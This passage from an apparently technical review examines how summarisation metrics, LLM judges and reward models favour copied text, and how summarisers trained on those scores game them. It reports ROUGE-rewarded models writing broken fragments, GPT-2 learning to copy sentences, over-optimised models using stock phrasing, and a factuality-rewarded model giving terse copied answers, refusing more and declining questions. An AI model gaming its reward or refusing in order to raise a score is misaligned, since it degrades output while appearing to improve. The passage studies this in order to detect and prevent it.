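Newer evaluators have a similar bias. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three versions of MiniCheck on 11 collections of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They grouped the claims by the share of their word pairs that also occurred in the document. In summaries and long answers, the evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap, which is what guessing would achieve. The evaluators also wrongly rejected many supported claims whose wording was very different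 from the source.

Both errors favour systems that copy. If a system copies a sentence about a trial but changes "reduced" to "increased", the evaluator may miss the mistake because almost every word matches. If another system reports the trial correctly in its own words, the evaluator may mark it down.

A separate problem affects claims that draw on distant parts of the source. Some evaluators can process only a few hundred words at once, so the software divides the document $d$ into chunks $d^{(1)}, \dots, d^{(K)}$ and accepts a claim $c$ if any one chunk supports it:

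$$A(d, c) = \max_{k} A\big(d^{(k)}, c\big)$$

Here $A$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. A claim that combines information from two chunks can be scored 0 even if the whole document supports it. Godbole and Jia isolated this effect by running the largest MiniCheck model on whole documents and then on chunks of about 500 tokens. They looked at claims whose matching word pairs did not all fall within one chunk. On eight of 11 datasets, splitting the document changed the verdict on more than 10% of these claims from supported to unsupported. The opposite change always affected fewer than 5%. In MS^2, a statement comparing a review's first study with its last would have this problem.

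An evaluator with a larger input limit still has to connect the facts. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from *The Lord of the Rings* in which an LLM judge gave full marks for factuality to a summary that said Sauron was pursuing Gandalf, when he was pursuing Frodo. On summaries of whole books, FActScore, which checks a text one small claim at a time, had a correlation of only 0.16 with human factuality ratings. The paper's own metric reached 0.47 by also consulting a map of character relationships extracted from the story in advance.

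Checking a summary only against its source can also penalise legitimate additions. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one dataset, the human writers summarised scientific papers for general readers and explained technical terms. When the researchers checked summaries only against the papers, the human ones scored below the models' average. Their scores recovered once the check included outside knowledge, because much of what the writers had added was true.

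In medical reviews, too, a metric that accepts only claims stated in the trial reports could mark the ibuprofen reviewers wrong for calling the evidence low-quality.

Even evaluators with similar overall accuracy can disagree about which claims are wrong. GPT-4-turbo and the largest MiniCheck model averaged 76.2% and 77.4% accuracy, with supported and unsupported claims weighted equally. But Godbole and Jia found that on five of 14 datasets (they had split one collection into four), the two models agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. Someone looking for a summarisation system's typical mistakes could therefore reach different conclusions with each model.

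Their rankings of systems were more reliable. The two evaluators misjudged 26% and 20% of the pairs, either by missing a significant difference or by reporting one that did not exist. However, whenever people found one system significantly better, neither evaluator significantly favoured the other system.

### Why a factuality score cannot show synthesis

Even a perfect factuality metric would miss a failure to combine sources, because it does not check whether a summary represents the evidence as a whole. If a system summarised the lung cancer trials by copying one favourable sentence, the metric should accept the summary, since one of the sources fully supports it.

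Common ways of handling long inputs can make this worse. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use a procedure that retrieves the passages most similar to each summary sentence $s_j$ and keeps the best score. The summary's score is the average over its $J$ sentences:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \max_{k}\, m(s_j, d_{j,k})$$

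where $d_{j,k}$ is the $k$-th passage retrieved for sentence $j$. A sentence copied from one trial finds its original and should score close to the maximum. The more useful statement that the trials disagree needs at least two of them for support, so it may score poorly against every passage. By this measure, the system that copied one result could beat the system that compared them.

Metrics that count separate claims also ignore whether those claims are relevant. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined VeriScore, which extracts the claims from a text and checks each one against web search results. Its precision is the number of supported claims $S$ divided by the total number of claims $T$. Adding $a$ claims that are true but irrelevant, or repeating supported ones, changes the precision to

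$$\frac{S + a}{T + a}$$

which is higher than $S/T$ whenever the original text contained an unsupported claim. If six of ten claims have support, precision is 0.60. Five irrelevant but true claims raise it to 11/15, or 0.73, without correcting anything.

For most of the models they tested, Amatya and colleagues found irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of the long answers. When they used a language model to filter them out, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on answers to general instructions. These figures are upper limits because human reviewers agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals. The texts were open-ended answers, not summaries, but the calculation would have the same weakness for summaries. A medical summary could pass with several true statements about how the researchers recruited patients and nothing about whether the treatment worked.

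The scores also depended on the evidence used for checking. When the researchers checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the models' ranking changed. The metric counts a true claim as wrong if the evidence does not mention it, so scores from different evidence collections are not comparable.

Mujahid and colleagues found that settings also affect metric scores for long documents. They applied six metrics to summaries of science fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments and groups of computer science papers. In one test, they varied how much text surrounded each retrieved sentence. AlignScore's average for the same court summaries was 0.36 with only the retrieved sentence, 0.52 with one neighbouring sentence on each side and 0.64 with two. SummaC-Conv's average rose only from 0.33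 to 0.34. Evaluators comparing two systems therefore have to keep the amount of surrounding text the same for both.

The researchers also repeated Ramprasad and Wallace's harmless edits, using GPT-4o to rewrite the summaries in seven ways. Scores from all six metrics changed to some extent. UniEval scores fell on all three datasets when negations were reworded, and AlignScore scores fell considerably when GPT-4o paraphrased or shortened the court summaries.

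On the stories and judgments, broad statements that resembled many parts of the source scored lower than specific ones. Mujahid and colleagues attribute this to evidence scattered through the text, which the metrics combine poorly. However, they had no human ratings of these summaries, so the broad statements may have scored lower because they contained more errors. On the computer science papers, broad statements often scored higher, possibly because several papers made the same claim, which gave the metric more chances to find a match. If so, a widely repeated claim is easier to verify than a comparison between papers, even though the reader may need the comparison.

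### What LLM judges prefer

LLM judges can consider a whole summary at once, but they may be less sensitive to errors than metrics that assess each sentence separately. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions with correct answers and made five versions of each answer, from an accurate paraphrase to one with many false details. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely each method's scores followed the number of errors. A method that always gave worse answers lower scores would get −1.

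Six open-weight judges scored between −0.70 and −0.86. Methods that split the answers into claims and checked each one against the correct answer did better, scoring between −0.94 and −0.96. Better models do not fully explain the advantage, because Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it split the answers into claims for a smaller model to check.

The experiment suits methods that count claims, because each worse answer contains more false details than the last. A judge could reasonably give one serious error more weight than three trivial ones, which would lower its agreement with the count. Gharsallah and colleagues also did not test harmless edits. Splitting a text into claims may therefore detect added errors better but still let irrelevant claims inflate the score, as with VeriScore. An evaluator choosing between the two methods should test how each responds to added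 errors and to padding.

Judges can also favour the style of machine-written text. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters choose between a human-written summary and a machine-written one of about the same length. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if it stayed the same. The judges rarely chose the human summary. For all but one, the preference for machine summaries grew as the two texts shared fewer words. When the texts were very similar, the judges tended to choose by position, with the larger models favouring the second summary and the smaller ones the first.

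No people rated these pairs, so the machine summaries may sometimes have been better. But the judges showed the same pattern with summaries by a model of only 1 billion parameters, so quality is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

Giving a judge two identical summaries avoids this uncertainty, because neither can be better. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), researchers labelled one copy as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older system. The judges declined to choose in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases. However, labels did influence their choices when the summaries differed, so passing this test does not mean that a judge ignores labels.

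The same study compared summaries by language models with those of four older methods that copy sentences, including LexRank. Three judges chose the language model's summary every time, and a fourth chose it at least 97% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a real difference in quality. That is probably part of the explanation, but a judge that simply preferred machine-written prose to copied sentences would produce the same result.

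Larger judges do not always favour machine-written summaries. Liu and colleagues had their five models judge each other's summaries and the human ones, but not their own, on five datasets, one of which had several sources per summary. The human summaries won between 70% and 95% of their comparisons, depending on the opponent, close to the 66% to 90% they won with human raters.

Several differences could explain why these results conflict with those of Fang and colleagues. The judges were far larger and the datasets were different. The judges also had to score informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately and rank the summaries overall, while Fang's team asked only for the best summary. The separate scores matter because the judges favoured the human summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, while several models matched or slightly beat them on coherence and conciseness.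 A judge that gives only an overall verdict could let smooth writing make up for missing content. None of the four scores, though, directly measures whether a summary reports that its sources disagree.

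## Training a summariser on the score

The checks so far use the score to measure a finished system. Developers can also train a system on the score by rewarding it for output the metric rates highly. A weakness in the metric then affects what the system learns to write, and the score can rise while the summaries get worse.

Ordinary supervised training makes the words of a reference summary more probable. Reinforcement learning instead lets the system write its own summaries, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. In the version that Paulus, Xiong and Socher used in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), the network writes two summaries of each article. It builds $\hat{y}$ by choosing the most probable word at each step and $y^s$ by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. If $r$ is the reward and $x$ the article, training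 minimises

$$L = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_{t} \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_{<t}, x)$$

When the random summary earns more than the other one, the bracket is negative, so minimising $L$ makes the random summary more probable.

Suppose the reward is ROUGE-L and the network usually outputs the correct paraphrase in the migraine example, which scores 0.125. If the network happens to restate the question instead, that output scores 0.737, and training makes it more likely. Once the restatement is the usual output, the network may happen to state the opposite finding, which scores 0.875, and training then makes that summary more likely. Only the correct finding in the reference's own words would score higher, at 1.

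The network only has to produce a high-scoring output by chance now and then, and each update makes that output more likely. It doesn't need to know the metric or intend to deceive anyone.

### Rewarding ROUGE

Paulus and colleagues trained one network on CNN/Daily Mail in three ways: with supervised training, with ROUGE-L as the reward, and with a mixture of the two. They then took 100 test articles and had five people rate each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which version had written it:

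| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Of the three versions, the one with the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores produced the least readable and least relevant summaries. It also beat a trivial baseline, the first three sentences of the article, which scored 39.2 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised version did not. Comparing the versions with this baseline would therefore have made the worst one look like the biggest advance.

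The most common fault of the summariser trained on the score was ending summaries with a string of broken sentences. One summary of a Formula 1 story scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the supervised version, although it contained the fragments "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Such fragments probably earn credit because their words are likely to appear in the reference, and ROUGE doesn't measure whether a sentence is complete. When the researchers tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

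The mixture fixed the readability problem because supervised training makes broken sentences unlikely, but it lowered ROUGE-L by 2.18 points. However, the raters did not score accuracy, and the mixture's summary of the same story includes the claim that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". In the article, the team-mates are Hamilton and Rosberg.

### Rewarding what people prefer

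One response is to replace ROUGE with human judgement. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using the language model GPT-2. Hired labellers read a text and chose the best of four summaries. The researchers used these choices to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which summary people will prefer, and used its output as the reward for GPT-2. They worked with CNN/Daily Mail and with TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts that their writers had summarised.

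After 60,000 labels, the models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. Nothing in the network's design encouraged copying. The researchers judged the accuracy of 30 summaries per dataset themselves, and labellers compared the copying models with several alternatives on 1,024 texts each:

| Summaries | Accurate: TL;DR | Accurate: CNN/Daily Mail | Labellers preferred the copying model: TL;DR | Labellers preferred the copying model: CNN/Daily Mail |
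|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model (60,000 labels) | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised training | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised training, then labels | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 80% | 74% |
| Human references | n/a | n/a | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences | n/a | n/a | 45% | 40% |

(The paper's text gives the copying model's accuracy as 90% and 95%, while the counts work out at 87% and 97%.)

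Copying gave the labellers part of what they wanted. They had instructions to mark down a summary that contained information not in the text, but none about copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and because those summaries were accurate, training made it copy more. The models that paraphrased would often swap names or merge sentences into false statements.

The model also copied somewhat selectively. On CNN/Daily Mail, it began its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Fully charged:". GPT-2 without fine-tuning also skipped such openings, so the model may not have learned this from fine-tuning.

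Ziegler and colleagues were more worried by the last two rows of the table. Accuracy alone does not obviously explain why labellers preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, which is a quick way to confirm its accuracy. They collected labels continuously during training, which made careless work hard to catch in time. On TL;DR, the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of the four-way choices, but with the labellers on only 38% or 46% (the paper gives both figures). Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

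The same group of labellers also did the final evaluation, so a high preference rate showed that training had satisfied them but could not show whether they were judging the right thing.

### When copying is a good policy

A follow-up at OpenAI helps separate the two explanations. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained and supervised their labellers much more closely, yet these labellers also preferred the first three sentences of CNN/Daily Mail articles to the reference summaries, rating them 6.23 out of 7 and the references 5.54. Length explained most of the gap, since adjusting for it reduced the rating of the copied sentences to 5.68.

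The researchers then read the 20 of 143 comparisons in which labellers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the reference summary. Thirteen of those references left out a key point, probably because journalists had written them for readers who could see the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article. The labellers therefore had good reasons to prefer the copied sentences on this dataset.

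In the Reddit TL;DR dataset, Ziegler and colleagues' labellers preferred a post's first three sentences to the human summary 97% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did poorly. The comparison is loose, because the second team had removed very short and very long human summaries and set a tighter length limit. Even so, it suggests that the first team's labellers rewarded copying for its own sake.

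Copying is a good policy when the copied sentences give readers what they need, but it exploits the judge when ratings stay high however poorly the system chooses those sentences. An evaluator can test for this by asking labellers to compare a good paraphrase with accurate sentences copied from unimportant parts of the text. If the labellers prefer the copied sentences, they are rewarding copying itself.

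The risk is greater with many sources. A labeller given 23 trial abstracts has a strong reason to search them for matching text instead of reading them. A favourable sentence from one of the lung cancer trials would pass that check, even though it misrepresents the evidence.

### Closer contact with labellers

Stiennon and colleagues switched from collecting labels continuously to collecting them in large batches, which left time to check the work. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which made ambiguous wording easier to notice. On a test set of two-way choices, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73%.

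The resulting models did not learn to copy the posts. After reinforcement learning, 46% of the word pairs in the summaries from the largest model, which has 6.7 billion parameters, came from the post, compared with 49% before. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after adjusting for length.

Better labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also used larger models and started from one already trained to imitate human summaries. In the 2019 experiments, which used the less reliable labellers, that starting point alone reduced whole-sentence copying from 71% to 6% on TL;DR and from 98% to 30% on CNN/Daily Mail. Isolating the effect of better labels would require an experiment that changed only how labellers were supervised.

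The method also required thousands of hours of labellers' time and, for the largest model, about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning.

### Optimising the reward too far

A reward model trained on careful labels can still make errors, because it has to generalise from a limited set of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on altered summaries. When the alteration reversed the roles of the people involved, the models scored the original higher at least 93% of the time. But they were biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the improved version higher only 63% to 66% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

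Most of the posts in the data came from forums where people ask for advice, and the smaller reward model had also learned this pattern. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, the model preferred the altered version about two-thirds of the time.

To limit the damage from such errors, both OpenAI teams subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi$ is the probability of a summary under the model in training and $\pi_0$ its probability under the starting model, the full reward is

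$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty discourages unusual outputs but doesn't forbid them. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value in the main 2020 runs, making a summary 1,000 times more probable lowers its reward by 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35. The net reward is still higher than for an ordinary summary if the reward model predicts that the unusual one would win more than 59% of comparisons between them.

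Stiennon and colleagues varied the penalty weight $\beta$ to test the effect of stronger optimisation, using an earlier version of the reward model. Labellers compared the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened further, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while the labellers' actual preference fell, until higher rewards went with worse summaries.

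Samples from an extreme case show what the reward model scored highly. Summaries of posts about gymnastics, a broken fridge and an ex-partner all used the same stock wording, including "stubbornly" and "negatively effecting". They still conveyed the rough gist of each post but were badly written.

In a separate test, the researchers optimised for each score without any training, by generating up to 2,048 summaries of each post and keeping the one that scored highest. Quality peaked earlier with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. Its scores matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the model trained on human preferences, which is no better than chance.

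The penalty also preserves the starting model's behaviour, including its faults. Before any summarisation training, the 2020 models took between 61% and 76% of their word pairs from the post, so penalising divergence from them does little to reduce copying.

### Rewarding factuality

Many factuality metrics, which check the output against its sources, favour copied text, and a model trained with such a metric as its reward learns to exploit that preference. Pham, Vu and colleagues measured the effect in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), where models wrote long answers to questions from several retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a checking model classified as supported by the passages, and it would work the same way for summaries.

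If $s_c$ is the share of copied sentences that have support, $s_a$ the share of the model's own sentences that do, and $\rho$ the proportion of sentences that are copied, then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one dataset, human annotators labelled 98.1% of copied sentences as supported, compared with 87.8% of sentences the models wrote themselves. At those rates, a model that copies nothing would score 0.878, one that copies half its sentences 0.930, and one that copies everything 0.981. Copying more raises the reward without making the model any better at writing accurate sentences.

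Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on this reward, and then tried two defences. These are the results on one set of questions:

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Factuality reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
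| With penalty for leaving the starting model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Without either penalty, the model nearly reached the maximum reward with 14-word answers that were mostly copied. The first penalty stopped the increase in copying, but the model learned to raise its score by refusing more often and giving emptier answers. With the second, it learned to do so by declining most of the questions.

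The problem arises partly because the usual algorithm rewards or penalises an answer as a whole, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer is rewarded along with the rest. Among sentences whose probability changed during training, the probability rose for 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the well-supported original ones, so training hardly distinguished between them.

The researchers' own remedy gives a sentence credit only if the model did not copy it, the passages support it and the question alone does not. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the typical error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. The models also copied less and refused less often than before training. These measurements came from separate models that were not used in the training. Human annotators confirmed the improvement in one setting,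 where the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

This remedy would stop a medical summariser from earning credit by restating the review's question. However, the trained models answered some questions that they should have declined, where the passages did not contain the answer. A close paraphrase also counts as original, so a model that reworded one favourable trial and ignored the others would still earn full credit.

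### Combining imperfect metrics

If each metric has its own faults, combining several might cancel some of them out. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson tried this in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026). A model wrote two similar summaries of each text, and two factuality metrics scored both. The researchers kept a pair only if the metrics agreed on which summary was better, which removed 27% to 37% of pairs. They then trained the model to make the preferred summary more probable than the other, without a separate reward model. In their earlier attempts to use metric scores directly as rewards, smaller models often lost abilities they already had.

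The researchers tested four models on two datasets, XSum and TL;DR. Scores on AlignScore and FactCC, which they had not used in training, rose for all eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was BART's on XSum, where AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6. However, ROUGE-L fell in all eight cases. ChatGPT, which the researchers used to judge overall quality, preferred the summaries produced before this training in seven cases, mainly because they contained more detail.

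The study does not report how much the summaries copied, which makes the gains hard to interpret. One of the training metrics, SBERTScore, compares each summary sentence with the most similar sentence in the source, so an exact copy gets the maximum score. The other, SummaC-Conv, tends to favour text taken from the source, as do AlignScore and FactCC. So all four metrics could improve if the models just stayed closer to the source.

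Using pairs of similar summaries should limit this problem, since two summaries that copy equally can differ only in other ways, but may not prevent it. When Pham and colleagues trained a model on pairs matched for copying, its share of copied words still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. Reporting coverage and density before and after training would show whether copying also increased here.

*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined ROUGE with rewards for important content and for logical consistency. The combination beat a ROUGE reward alone on all four metrics tested, and human raters found its summaries more readable and relevant than those of See and colleagues' network. The raters did not compare its summaries with those of the version trained on ROUGE alone, so it is unclear whether the extra rewards prevented the damage that Paulus and colleagues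 had seen.

A reward for informativeness also needs another reward to balance it. *MaxIM* (2026) describes a system that updates a summary as new material arrives. When its developers removed the reward for consistency and kept only the one for informativeness, contradictions in summaries of conversations rose from 4.27% to 6.48%. But developers who combine rewards have to decide how much each one counts, and a poor choice can improve one quality while harming another.

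A summariser can score well without covering all its sources. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to summarise several kinds of information about a person. One reward measured how confidently the summary led to a correct prediction about that person. The model learned to write mostly about the person's activities, which were the most useful for prediction, and included little from the other sources. A medical summariser could similarly learn to rely on whichever trial best predicts the reviewers' conclusion.

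Rewarding a summariser for giving the right effect direction would target the finding itself, but training on Delta-EI could make it say "insufficient evidence" by default even more often, because that answer already scores well on the metric.

Whatever the reward, evaluators need a measure that was not used in training and does not share the reward's biases. One option is to read the summaries. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewarded summaries for matching the topics of their sources, and two of the researchers read 200 summaries to check whether the model was repeating topic words to raise its score. They found no such pattern, which they attributed partly to a length penalty. The check covered only that shortcut. Testing whether the model had also stopped using some of its sources would have required deleting sources and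 seeing whether the summaries changed.
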